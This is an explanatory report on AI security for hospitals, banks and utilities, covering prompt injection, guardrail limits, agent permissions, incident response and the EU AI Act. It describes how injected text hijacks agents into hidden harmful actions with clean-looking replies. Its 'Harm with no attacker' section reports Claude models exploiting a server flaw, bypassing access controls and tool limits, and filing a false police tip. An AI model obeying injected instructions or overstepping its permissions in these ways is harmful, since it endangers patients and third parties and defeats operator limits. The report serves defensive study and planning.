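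An AI tool adopted to advise operators may later be allowed to act on its own. Energy Central's *AI and Critical Infrastructure* predicted in February 2025 that power companies would soon face "overwhelming pressure" to let AI make operational decisions. The change could be as small as a setting that lets routine recommendations take effect without an operator's approval. Under CIP-002, that setting could turn a planning aid into a BES Cyber System, so the utility should require a new classification before anyone can switch it on.

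## Prompt injection and AI agents

Prompt injection is the hardest problem for the CSF because a security team can specify the outcome it wants but cannot buy or build anything that guarantees it. When a patient's message tells a hospital's AI assistant to do something, no program can reliably determine whether the patient is making an ordinary request or trying to take control of the assistant. A grid operator can catch a false forecast by comparing it with a simpler one, because both are numbers, but a hospital has no equivalent check for text.

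### Why the database repair does not carry over

Security teams often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands in a text field. Developers can stop SQL injection with a parameterised query. They send the database a command with a gap in it, such as "find the patient whose surname is ___", and the database interprets the command before it receives the surname. If a visitor types a command into the surname field, the database treats that text as a surname to search for and does not run it.

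A language model has no such step. It receives the hospital's standing instructions, the patient's message and the retrieved record as one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and repeatedly predicts the next token. Training can teach a model to give some parts of the sequence more weight, but no software enforces this learned tendency as a rule.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous. David C writes in the centre's blog post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers may never be able to stop prompt injection as completely as they can stop SQL injection. The post describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a highly privileged program that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can usually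 fix such a program, but David C expects language models to remain confusable and advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for the task.

Developers can partly defend against prompt injection by marking which text is data, or by training a model to prioritise trusted instructions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of research on agents, concludes that such training reduces the risk but does not eliminate it, and notes that researchers have tested it mainly on models that were not working as agents.

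### How well defences hold up

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that Gray Swan, a security company, ran with support from AI developers and the British and US governments' AI institutes. In the competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models through emails, web pages, files and similar material. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the model take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final reply. In one scenario, an email assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and omits it from its summary, so the user never learns of the deadline.

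Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates of 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts throughout the competition, which suggests that participants were not running out of attacks that worked. However, many of the successful attacks may have been variations on one idea, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates. The conditions also favoured the attackers, who could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper limit for attacks in a single exchange. They did not test attacks that spanned several exchanges.

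Developers now publish their own results. The figures below for Anthropic's models come from VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, an earlier VentureBeat article, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

| Model | Test | Success without added safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Computer use, within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
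| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Browser, per attempt | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 3.7% | 0% |

The tests differ too much to compare all three rows directly, but Gray Swan's own benchmark shows a real improvement. The attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, which beat the record Anthropic had reported for its Mythos 5 model. One of the added safeguards for Opus 5 scans incoming text for hidden instructions and another blocks dangerous actions, so an attacker has to get past both.

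Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what attackers try, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. In OpenAI's tests, the Sol version of GPT-5.6 failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks but 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Both figures are far below the 94% that researchers recorded for small models in simulated medical conversations.

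Attackers are more likely to succeed if they keep trying. Without safeguards, a single attempt on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% after 200 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 25, so the model evidently resisted some scenarios well and failed in others after repeated attempts. In a constrained coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts, even without added safeguards.

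Test results also depend on how the attacks are designed. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) found that fewer than 1% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded against an email assistant. When they used a system that adapted its attacks to how the assistant judged a situation, 96.7% succeeded. A vendor that honestly reports only its results against fixed attacks could therefore still mislead a buyer.

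Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested two commonly used filters on 8,400 emails, half of which claimed that the assistant had some authority to act. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. On one task, a model that developers had trained to resist injection did worse than the original. When the user had asked only for a summary, the trained model sent unauthorised replies to 88% of the emails that claimed authority, compared with 54% for the original. Both models ignored a large set of more conventional attacks, so the training had not made the model more vulnerable in general. But a hospital that chose the trained model for its security would have increased its risk of unauthorised replies to emails that claim authority.

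### NIST's proof about guardrails

Guardrails are the rules, filters and other safeguards that block unwanted prompts or outputs. In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, a senior NIST scientist who led the writing of its taxonomy of attacks. Vassilev concludes that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt an attacker might devise.

The proof adapts the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that no finite, consistent set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) starts from an organisation's policy on which prompts are unacceptable. A "checker", C, examines a statement T and a proposed proof p, and returns 1 only if T is true and p proves it. The theorem is that for any checker there is a true statement T for which no p makes C(T, p) equal 1.

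Vassilev assumes that every guardrail works by computation and can therefore be treated as a checker. In the first version of the theorem, prompts can be any length and computing power is unlimited. The set of unacceptable prompts is infinite, because anyone can make such a prompt longer by adding harmless text. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Choose a number n. For an unacceptable prompt x, let T be the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".
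2. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, T must be true for some of them.
3. Write a search program that goes through all unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of T.
4. This program can be short, because only the number n in it grows. If n is one million, writing it down takes about 20 bits. Suppose the rest of the program takes 10,000.
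5. If the search ever succeeded, a program of about 10,020 bits would have output a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million. That is a contradiction, so the search never succeeds, and the checker can never verify T even where it is true.

Real models limit prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev extends the theorem to this case and points out that "there are not enough resources on Earth" to test them all. The extension is weak where short programs can output every unacceptable prompt. T is then false for all of those prompts, and Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because no checker can verify a falsehood. But the theorem requires a true statement that the checker fails to verify, and no such statement exists in this case.

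The larger difficulty is that the theorem alone does not show that attackers can evade every set of guardrails. The theorem concerns a statement about a program's length that no checker can verify, but a filter can block a prompt without knowing that length. Suppose a hospital forbids any message containing the word "password". There are infinitely many such messages, and a one-line filter catches them all, even though the theorem still applies to that filter.

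NIST's conclusion needs the further premise that useful policies depend on what a text means and that no finite list of rules settles this for every text. Vassilev supports this premise with examples of ambiguity, such as a question about how people break banks' encryption, which could come from a historian, a student or a thief. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian address the premise more directly with an informal argument. An email asks an agent to pay a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. An agent that cannot check such claims must risk either paying an attacker who lies about the approval or refusing a genuine refund.

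Together with the test results, this makes a good case that no fixed set of guardrails will stop every attack on a useful language model. Guardrails are still useful, because the proof doesn't show attackers how to find a prompt that works or indicate how rare such prompts are. A filter that forces an attacker to make 10,000 attempts instead of ten gives the hospital time to notice. The argument also hardly applies to limits outside the model. If the records database refuses all requests for other patients' records, an attacker can't get them by persuading the assistant to ask.

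Vassilev recommends constant red-team testing, continuous updates against newly discovered attacks, and preparation to limit damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make finding a new attack require more resources than attackers have. However, more updates do not always improve security. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may repeat the same attack many times. A hospital should therefore ask its vendor how varied the tests were and whether the updated model resists attacks that were not part of its training.

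### The CSF's cycle and one-time certificates

The CSF fits Vassilev's advice fairly well. Organisations using it repeatedly compare their current and target states, its Identify Function includes a Category on improvement, and its Respond and Recover Functions exist because some attacks will succeed. A hospital could use existing outcomes for both red-team tests (ID.IM-02, on improvements from security tests) and damage control (RS.MI-01, on containing incidents).

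In NIST's five steps, an organisation repeats the exercise when something changes, and most security teams will take this to mean changes to their own systems. This timing is a weakness for prompt injection, because attackers can learn a new way to deceive an assistant that has not changed. The draft Profile does not help, since it gives ID.IM-02, which covers improvements identified from security tests and exercises, its lowest priority under Secure. A hospital could set its own schedule, such as a monthly test that includes newly published attacks, with a deadline for acting on the results.

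A more serious problem is that certification at a single point in time goes out of date. If an assessor certifies that the assistant resisted 1,000 attacks in March, that result becomes less informative as attackers develop new techniques, and it may not apply at all once the vendor replaces the model. Dziemian and colleagues note that newer attacks have defeated defences whose developers had reported attack success rates of 0%, and they plan to repeat their competition every quarter for this reason.

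A certificate could still be useful if it covered things that change more slowly. An assessor could confirm which records the assistant's account can open, how often the vendor runs new tests and how quickly it responds to a successful attack. The test result should state the date, the model version and the number of attempts, and should expire when the model changes.

### Identity and authority for agents

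Prompt injection can make an assistant that only drafts text mislead its reader, but an agent can also act on the injected instruction, so its permissions matter at least as much as its resistance to attack. NIST's main document on the subject is *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026), a concept paper for a project at the agency's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence.

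Booth and colleagues start from how access systems already identify people, verify their identities and control what they may do. They want these systems to tell agents from humans, and logs to link each action to the agent that took it. Delegation links the agent to the person it acts for. For example, an agent that manages a nurse's calendar would have its own identity, and every change it made would also be linked to the nurse.

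They propose building on existing standards such as OAuth, which lets one program give another limited access without sharing a password. The second program receives a token, a digital pass that can specify what its holder may do and when the pass expires. They also propose tracking where an agent's prompts and data come from, so that an access system could treat an action differently if the agent had just read an email from a stranger.

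Booth and colleagues raise many of the hardest points only as questions for reviewers. Least privilege requires an organisation to know what access a task needs, and they ask how to determine this when an agent's actions are not fully predictable. They also ask how to judge the sensitivity of information that an agent has combined. For example, a list of appointments and a list of the HIV clinic's doctors may each seem harmless, but together they could reveal a diagnosis. Other questions cover how to tie an agent's actions to a human's approval and how to limit the damage after an injection succeeds.

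The project would begin with agents inside organisations, where there is more control over what they can access. Systems that only retrieve documents and answer questions are outside its scope, and agents that deal with the public may be left to a later phase. Like NIST's planned overlay for generative AI, the project therefore leaves out the hospital's assistant.

NIST received more than 600 formal responses to the paper. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference talk on 10 November, still calls the demonstration project "planned". NIST has not published its draft overlay for agents either, so organisations have to make these decisions now without finished NIST guidance.

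### An assistant that can change records

Suppose the hospital has 50,000 patients and its assistant answers 200 messages a day. The hospital now wants the assistant to reschedule appointments and record the allergies and medicines that patients report. Patients can attach letters from other clinics, so someone other than the patient may write a malicious instruction. When planning, the hospital assumes that the model will obey any such instruction.

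| What the assistant may do | Worst result of one deceived conversation |
|---|---|
| Read and change every record | An attacker alters or copies all 50,000 records |
| Read and change only the record of the patient who has logged in | One patient's record contains a false allergy or medicine |
| The same, but a nurse approves every clinical change | One patient misses an appointment, unless the nurse also approves a false entry |

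The second row depends on where the hospital enforces the limit. An attacker can try to override an instruction telling the assistant to stay within one record, because the instruction is only text. Instead, the patient portal should issue a token when the patient logs in. The token names that patient, lists the permitted actions and expires after the conversation, and the database checks it at every request. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which proposes a zero-trust design for AI agents in healthcare, describes a case in which someone took over an agent by changing their display name to pose as another user. Changing a display name would not affect a token issued at login.

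The portal should also be the assistant's only way to reply, since an agent that can send email could pass the patient's record to an outsider. If the assistant tries to open a second record, the database should block the request and alert staff. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine their attacks, so failed requests may reveal an attack early.

These limits apply to each conversation, but an attacker may reach many. If the malicious text is in a leaflet that the assistant consults for every reply, it could affect 200 patients a day, or 600 if staff take three days to notice. The hospital can add a daily cap. If the assistant normally moves 20 appointments a day, the system could stop it at 40 and call a member of staff, which would limit the damage on the first day to at most 40 wrong appointments. The cap would work just as well if the assistant made the changes by mistake,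 without an attacker.

Approval works only if the nurse sees the right information. Many of the successful attacks in Gray Swan's competition left the user with a normal-looking reply, so the assistant's summary is poor evidence of what it has done. The approval screen should take the proposed change directly from the database and show it beside the patient's original message. The length of the queue would alert the nurse if the assistant suddenly proposed changes for all 200 patients, but one false entry among 20 genuine ones would be much harder to spot.

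A team applying PR.AA-05, which covers least privilege, would probably find the shared account and restrict it. The team might not arrive at David C's stricter recommendation that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Access systems do not reduce people's permissions in this way. A nurse keeps the same permissions after reading a stranger's letter because the hospital trusts the nurse not to obey it. The hospital should not trust the assistant in the same way, so the assistant should lose the ability to change the record as soon as it opens an attachment from another clinic.

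### What the limits cost

That rule would make the assistant less useful. Records often need changing because of letters from other clinics, and in those cases the assistant could only draft the change. If nurses had to approve 20 clinical changes a day at three minutes each, they would spend an hour a day on work the hospital had hoped to automate.

The one-record limit also causes problems for families. A mother who writes from her own account about her son's medicine would get no help until the hospital had registered her as his representative. Even moving an appointment requires some information about other patients, because the assistant has to check which times are free. The hospital could build a small service that returns free times without names, but someone would have to pay for and maintain it.

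More elaborate designs separate untrusted text from the part of the system that makes decisions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes this isolation as effective, but notes that it makes the system more complex and limits how well an agent can combine information from several sources. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded in one benchmark of a defence for groups of agents that pass work to each other. In a separate benchmark, the agents completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks on average than with safeguards applied to each agent individually. That is a small loss, although a hospital's tasks may depend more on outside text than the benchmark's did.

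The hospital can recover some of the lost usefulness by having the assistant check claims against other records. If a pharmacist's message says that a doctor has approved a new dose, the assistant can look for the approval in the prescribing system, which the message cannot alter. This works only for facts that the hospital already records reliably. When a patient reports a new allergy, there may be no record to check it against, and a nurse will have to ask the patient.

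## Responding to AI incidents

Limiting an assistant's permissions reduces the harm it can do, but a hospital still needs a plan for when it starts giving bad advice. NIST's general guide to handling security incidents is SP 800-61. The current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues), recasts the guide as a Community Profile of CSF 2.0. When NIST released it, the agency stressed that all six Functions matter in incident response, though most of the work during an incident falls under Detect, Respond and Recover.

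### Detecting a fault with no obvious cause

Suppose a clinician who reads a daily sample of the hospital assistant's replies finds one that tells a patient with a sore knee to take ibuprofen. The patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and the combination can cause serious bleeding. A similar reply turns up the following week. The service is running normally and no alarm has gone off. At least three explanations are plausible:

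- An attacker edited a leaflet on joint pain that the assistant consults.
- The vendor switched to a new version of the underlying model.
- The hospital pharmacy changed how it lists medicines, and the assistant no longer recognises warfarin in the record.

Under DE.AE-08, an organisation declares an incident when events meet criteria it has set in advance. If the hospital's criteria cover only intrusions, stolen data and outages, two bad replies will not meet them, and the clinician may correct the advice and take no further action. The hospital could add a criterion for AI, such as any reply that could have caused serious injury.

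The investigators then need evidence from several places.

| Evidence | Usual holder | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's message and the reply | Hospital | An instruction hidden in the message |
| The full prompt, including standing instructions | Vendor | A change to the instructions |
| The model version and settings | Vendor, or the developer that supplies it | An update shortly before the first bad reply |
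| The records and leaflets retrieved, as they were at the time | Hospital, if it saves copies | A planted sentence, or a medicine list without warfarin |
| Tool calls and database requests | Hospital and vendor | Attempts to open other patients' records |

Saved copies of documents are the easiest evidence to forget. If someone has since corrected a leaflet, a log entry with only its title will not show what the leaflet said at the time of the incident. The hospital also needs to know how long the vendor keeps its part of the evidence, because if a fault takes two months to notice, a 30-day log may no longer include the relevant entries.

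To investigate why the assistant recommended ibuprofen, the vendor could replay the patient's message while changing one thing at a time. It would run each version perhaps 50 times, since a language model can give different answers to the same question. This method is more reliable than having staff ask the assistant for its reasons, because the answer would be newly generated text that may sound plausible but is not a record of what happened.

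Suppose the new model recommends ibuprofen in 31 of 50 replays with the current leaflet, and the old model in one. Neither model recommends it with the publisher's original leaflet, and restoring the old format of the medicine list makes no difference. The investigators now know that someone planted an instruction in the leaflet, which the old model usually ignored and the new one usually follows. If they had considered only the date of the update, they would have blamed the vendor and left the malicious leaflet in place.

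This test is possible only if the vendor can still run the old model. Otherwise, the hospital could compare saved replies from before and after the update, but this is weaker evidence because the patients asked different questions.

### Limiting the harm before the cause is known

The hospital should act before these results arrive. It can save the evidence, then send all questions about medicines to nurses while the assistant continues to handle appointments. This would satisfy RS.MI-01, which requires incidents to be contained, whichever explanation proves correct. If the investigators find signs that the assistant has tried to open other records, they should disconnect it entirely.

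Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that organisations may shut down far more than necessary when they cannot see why an AI system made a decision or tell how much an incident has affected. For example, a hospital that can only switch off its entire AI assistant cannot keep the harmless parts running. Japan AISI proposes judging AI systems by how well an organisation can observe and contain them.

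Good records also make it easier to find the patients at risk. If the attacker edited the leaflet 40 days ago and the assistant answers 200 messages a day, staff would have 8,000 replies to check. They cannot check only the replies sent since the vendor's update 12 days ago, because the old model sometimes followed the instruction too. But if the hospital logged which documents the assistant used for each reply, and it used the leaflet four times a day, staff could read the 160 relevant replies in an afternoon and call the patients.

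### Why a backup may restore the fault

In this example, the attacker changed the leaflet 40 days ago, so a hospital that keeps nightly backups for 30 days has no clean copy. The hospital needs the publisher's original, or a version that a named clinician approved and stored where the assistant's accounts cannot alter it.

The other two causes would need different repairs. If the model update alone were at fault, the hospital would have nothing of its own to restore and would need the vendor to return to the old version. If the pharmacy's new medicine list were the problem, restoring a backup would help only until the pharmacy system next sent data in the new format.

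Under RC.RP-05, an organisation should verify restored systems and confirm that they are working normally. For a conventional server, this can mean comparing files with known good copies. For the assistant, the hospital would also replay the messages that failed and try many similar ones. If it tried 300 medicine questions and got no dangerous replies, the true rate on questions of that kind could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. At 20 such questions a day, a 1% rate would produce one dangerous reply every five days on average, so it would be sensible for nurses to approve replies about medicines for the first few weeks.

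Ransomware against AI systems is another reason to plan recovery in advance. *New Framework Puts Ransomware Resilience for AI Systems in Focus* (Poireault, 2026) describes RAID-AI, a free online self-assessment that two specialists in AI bills of materials released in October. Security teams rate their own controls from zero to five, and the tool maps the controls to CSF 2.0. A team could use it to prepare a Current Profile, but the tool does not check the answers, so a high score does not prove that a hospital could rebuild its assistant. The evidence on the threat is also limited. One of the two cases Poireault cites is an unconfirmed claim by hackers that they stole AI models from the drug company Novo Nordisk.

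### Developers, deployers and users

At least three organisations have to cooperate in the leaflet incident. The hospital can stop the service and call patients, the vendor can change the standing instructions, and only the developer can alter the model. Other hospitals may use the same leaflet with the same model, and somebody has to tell them about the problem. One CSF outcome is to include suppliers in incident planning (GV.SC-08), but each hospital has to turn it into duties that its suppliers will accept.

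NIST heard about such problems at a workshop on 14 May 2026, which drew more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces the resulting report, IR 8621, published in November. It covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, and examines gaps in how organisations prepare for and respond to both. NIST names several areas for further work:

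- updating SP 800-61 and its other guidelines on incident response;
- resources to help model developers prepare for incidents;
- monitoring and collecting evidence;
- sharing information about incidents;
- clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

The third and fifth are the most urgent for the hospital because it cannot investigate without records that belong to other companies. Robert Saul, who manages a customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, says in NIST's (2026) workshop abstracts that organisations are deploying AI faster than they are updating their response plans.

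In its opening slides for the workshop, NIST proposed two workstreams. One would update cybersecurity practices for attacks on AI, and the other would produce recommendations on misuse and malfunction, with a focus on harm to national security and public safety. This division suits the specialists who will write the guidance, but a hospital that does not yet know whether it was attacked may not know which guidance applies. Both documents could start with the same steps: saving the evidence, limiting the harm and finding the people affected.

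Misuse does not fit neatly into either workstream. In slides on AI incident databases, McGregor classifies a hosted model fulfilling a request it is supposed to refuse as a security incident. On this view, a person who tricks the hospital's assistant into writing a fake prescription has breached its security, even if nobody else's data was at risk.

Hospitals can practise responding to AI incidents before the guidance arrives. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play about the failure of a fictional AI system. A hospital should invite its vendor to such an exercise, and could use it to check whether the vendor staffs its emergency line on Sundays.

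### Harm with no attacker

Someone was to blame for the leaflet incident, but an AI agent can also harm someone else's system without being told to. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the company did not disclose how many incidents it found or how many transcripts it reviewed, so outsiders cannot calculate how often this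 happens.

*Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Lund, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 used a Philadelphia police form to claim that it might have seen someone matching a description near the scene of an unsolved murder. The model was generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Anthropic had told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything "destructive", but had not ruled out submitting forms.

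These events count as security incidents if they meet the definition in SP 800-61, which NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) reproduces. An event meets it if, without lawful authority, it jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system. An event also meets it by violating, or imminently threatening to violate, a law, security policy or acceptable-use policy. The definition does not require a human attacker, so running commands on someone else's server through a software flaw counts, at least for the server's owner.

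The police tip is a harder case and would probably qualify only on a broad reading. Anyone may use the form, Claude saw no confidential data, and the website kept working. A false statement in a murder file would damage the integrity of the police's information in the everyday sense, but security teams usually reserve the term for unauthorised changes. Laws against false reports generally cover people who know they are lying, a test that is hard to apply to software.

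NIST, NSA and CISA use the term "control incident" for a case in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits. One example is communicating with outsiders without authorisation. The same event can also be a cybersecurity incident, a term that covers what happens to a system or its information rather than what an AI system does.

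However, they count an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, because an adversary directed it. If hidden text on a webpage had told Claude to submit the same tip, the primary cause would have been an attack, so the event would not have been a control incident. An investigator would again need the retrieved page to tell the difference. The vendor's faulty update in the hospital example might fit neither definition, since an authorised company changed the model and the assistant only answered questions.

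The ten practices in the guidance are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also apply to deployers. Many cite CSF outcomes. Hospitals and banks could easily adopt one of them, a channel through which outsiders can report an agent's behaviour. According to Rijo, the operator of a link-shortening service did contact Anthropic.

The Philadelphia police could not have used such a channel, because they did not know that an AI model had written the tip. Claude submitted it on 18 July 2026. According to the police account quoted by Lund, Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Detection took 72 days and notification another nine. The tip had gone to spam and never reached homicide investigators, but Anthropic's safeguards played no part in that.

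Anthropic found most of the cases by reviewing old transcripts, first for more serious incidents and only later for behaviour of this kind. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how easily such a review can miss something. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts identified three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, but it missed a fourth, from January 2026, because it left out a set of transcripts that staff found only in August.

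Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The scan found no further cases as serious. The same two-stage method would suit a hospital's far smaller logs, if the hospital has kept them. Anthropic also suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring worked reliably.

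### Who has to report

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing, which is an ongoing exchange among developers, researchers and governments, from incident reporting, which is a formal notice to an authority. Hospitals, banks and utilities already have to report incidents, but lawmakers and regulators wrote most of the rules with stolen data and interrupted services in mind.

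| Organisation | Main federal duty | If nobody takes data and no service stops |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Under HIPAA, notify patients within 60 days of discovering a breach of their data | No HIPAA report. If the AI is a medical device that may have contributed to a death or serious injury, a report within 10 working days |
| Bank | Notify its federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a computer-security incident has materially disrupted its operations, or probably will | A report only if the bad outputs seriously degrade an important service |
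| Utility | Under CIP-008, report within one hour of determining that an attack has compromised or disrupted a covered grid system | A report if someone has compromised a covered system, even without a power cut |

The hospital in the leaflet case would probably not have to file a federal report, because the attacker saw no patient data and an assistant that answers routine messages may not be a medical device. Some states require hospitals to report medical errors, but only if a patient is seriously injured. A bank whose chatbot gives customers wrong advice would also have little to report unless the problem affected a large part of its business.

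The utility faces the strictest reporting rule for this situation, because tampering with a covered system can be reportable even if it does not interrupt power. But the rule would not apply to an advisory assistant outside the covered systems, or to a supplier's faulty update with no sign of malice. The one-hour reporting deadline also starts only when the utility determines that the incident qualifies, which could take weeks if it cannot tell an attack from a bad update.

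The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 directs CISA to write a rule requiring covered organizations to report substantial cyber incidents to it within 72 hours. These incidents include a substantial loss of integrity, so the law could cover a poisoned model even if the model never stops running. It would be less likely to cover a model that fails without an attack.

A hospital could set itself a stricter rule, requiring staff to tell the vendor the same day about any AI reply that might have caused serious injury and to warn affected patients without waiting to learn the cause. The vendor could agree in its contract to pass the warning on to other customers that use the same model or leaflet.

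## The European Union's security requirements for high-risk AI

The European Union's AI Act places security duties directly on the companies that supply certain AI systems. In the leaflet incident, by contrast, only a contract could oblige the vendor to supply the logs and the old version of the model that the hospital needed. Unlike the CSF, which is a voluntary framework for organisations, the Act is a binding law about products. It also applies to vendors outside the EU, such as an American company that sells a high-risk system to a hospital in Lyon.

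### The attacks named in Article 15

Under Article 15, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The Act uses "robustness" for resilience to errors and faults, and "cybersecurity" for resilience to attackers. The European Commission's explanatory page, *Article 15*, adds that the instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the supplier measured it.

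Article 15(5) names five weaknesses that the supplier's technical measures must address "where appropriate":

- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, which here means tampering with pre-trained components used in training;
- adversarial examples, or evasion;
- attacks on confidentiality, such as extracting training data;
- flaws in the model.

The measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for such attacks, where "control" means limiting their consequences. Prompt injection is not on the list, but the wording on adversarial examples probably covers it, because an injected instruction is an input designed to make a model err.

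The article is more specific than the CSF about threats, but no more specific about how much protection is enough. It sets no maximum error rate and doesn't specify how many attacks a system must withstand.

### Which systems count as high-risk

The Act classifies two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and needs an outside assessment before sale. Annex I lists the relevant product laws, including those on medical devices. The second covers AI with the sensitive uses listed in Annex III.

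| Sector | High-risk | Probably not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | A scan reader that needs outside assessment as a medical device; a system that triages emergency patients | A documentation assistant that only drafts notes |
| Finance | A model that scores individuals' creditworthiness, or prices their life or health insurance | A model that detects payment fraud |
| Energy | A safety component in the supply of electricity, gas or heating | A demand forecast that staff review |

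The hospital's message assistant may be a medical device if the vendor intends it to advise individual patients on their medicines, but it probably isn't one if it only moves appointments.

The Act's high-risk categories reflect possible harm to people's health, safety and rights, not how attractive a system is to attackers. For example, the credit scoring category exempts fraud detection, even though criminals have an obvious reason to attack fraud models.

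Energy is the hardest sector to classify. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Such a system has a direct safety function. An agent that opens circuit breakers might also qualify as high-risk because its failure could endanger people, but an error in a forecast would lead to injury less directly. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat electricity as a separate use case. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the draft's test for infrastructure as a "narrow gateway". Many of the AI tools that utilities use may therefore fall outside Article 15.

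### Providers and deployers

The provider must meet Article 15. This is the company that develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. An organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital that buys a scan reader, is a deployer. It must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Keeping logs would have helped in the leaflet incident, where the attack began 40 days before anyone noticed.

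A bank that builds a credit model for its own use is both provider and deployer. A deployer can also become a provider by substantially modifying a high-risk system or by giving a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk before. For example, a hospital that used a general writing assistant to decide which emergency patients to see first could take on the provider's duties, even if it wrote no software.

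### Dates after the 2026 changes

High-risk systems do not have to meet Article 15 yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the EU adopted as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), postponed the requirements. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

| Type of system | Original date | Current date |
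|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as credit scoring and electricity safety | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

*EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that banks still had to start telling customers about chatbots in August 2026. That duty concerns transparency, so a bank can meet it even if its chatbot is easy to manipulate.

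McCann FitzGerald explains that infrastructure systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption spares operators from replacing working equipment. It also gives vendors a reason to avoid major redesigns, even those that would make an old model harder to attack.

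The requirements may change for some systems. According to the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which high-risk systems can have some requirements limited without reducing overall protection.

### How a general duty becomes a test

The EU relies on harmonised standards, which the Commission asks European standards bodies to write, to define "appropriate" in terms a company can test. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that a system has a "presumption of conformity" if it conforms to a standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider may choose another method but has to make its own case that it is good enough.

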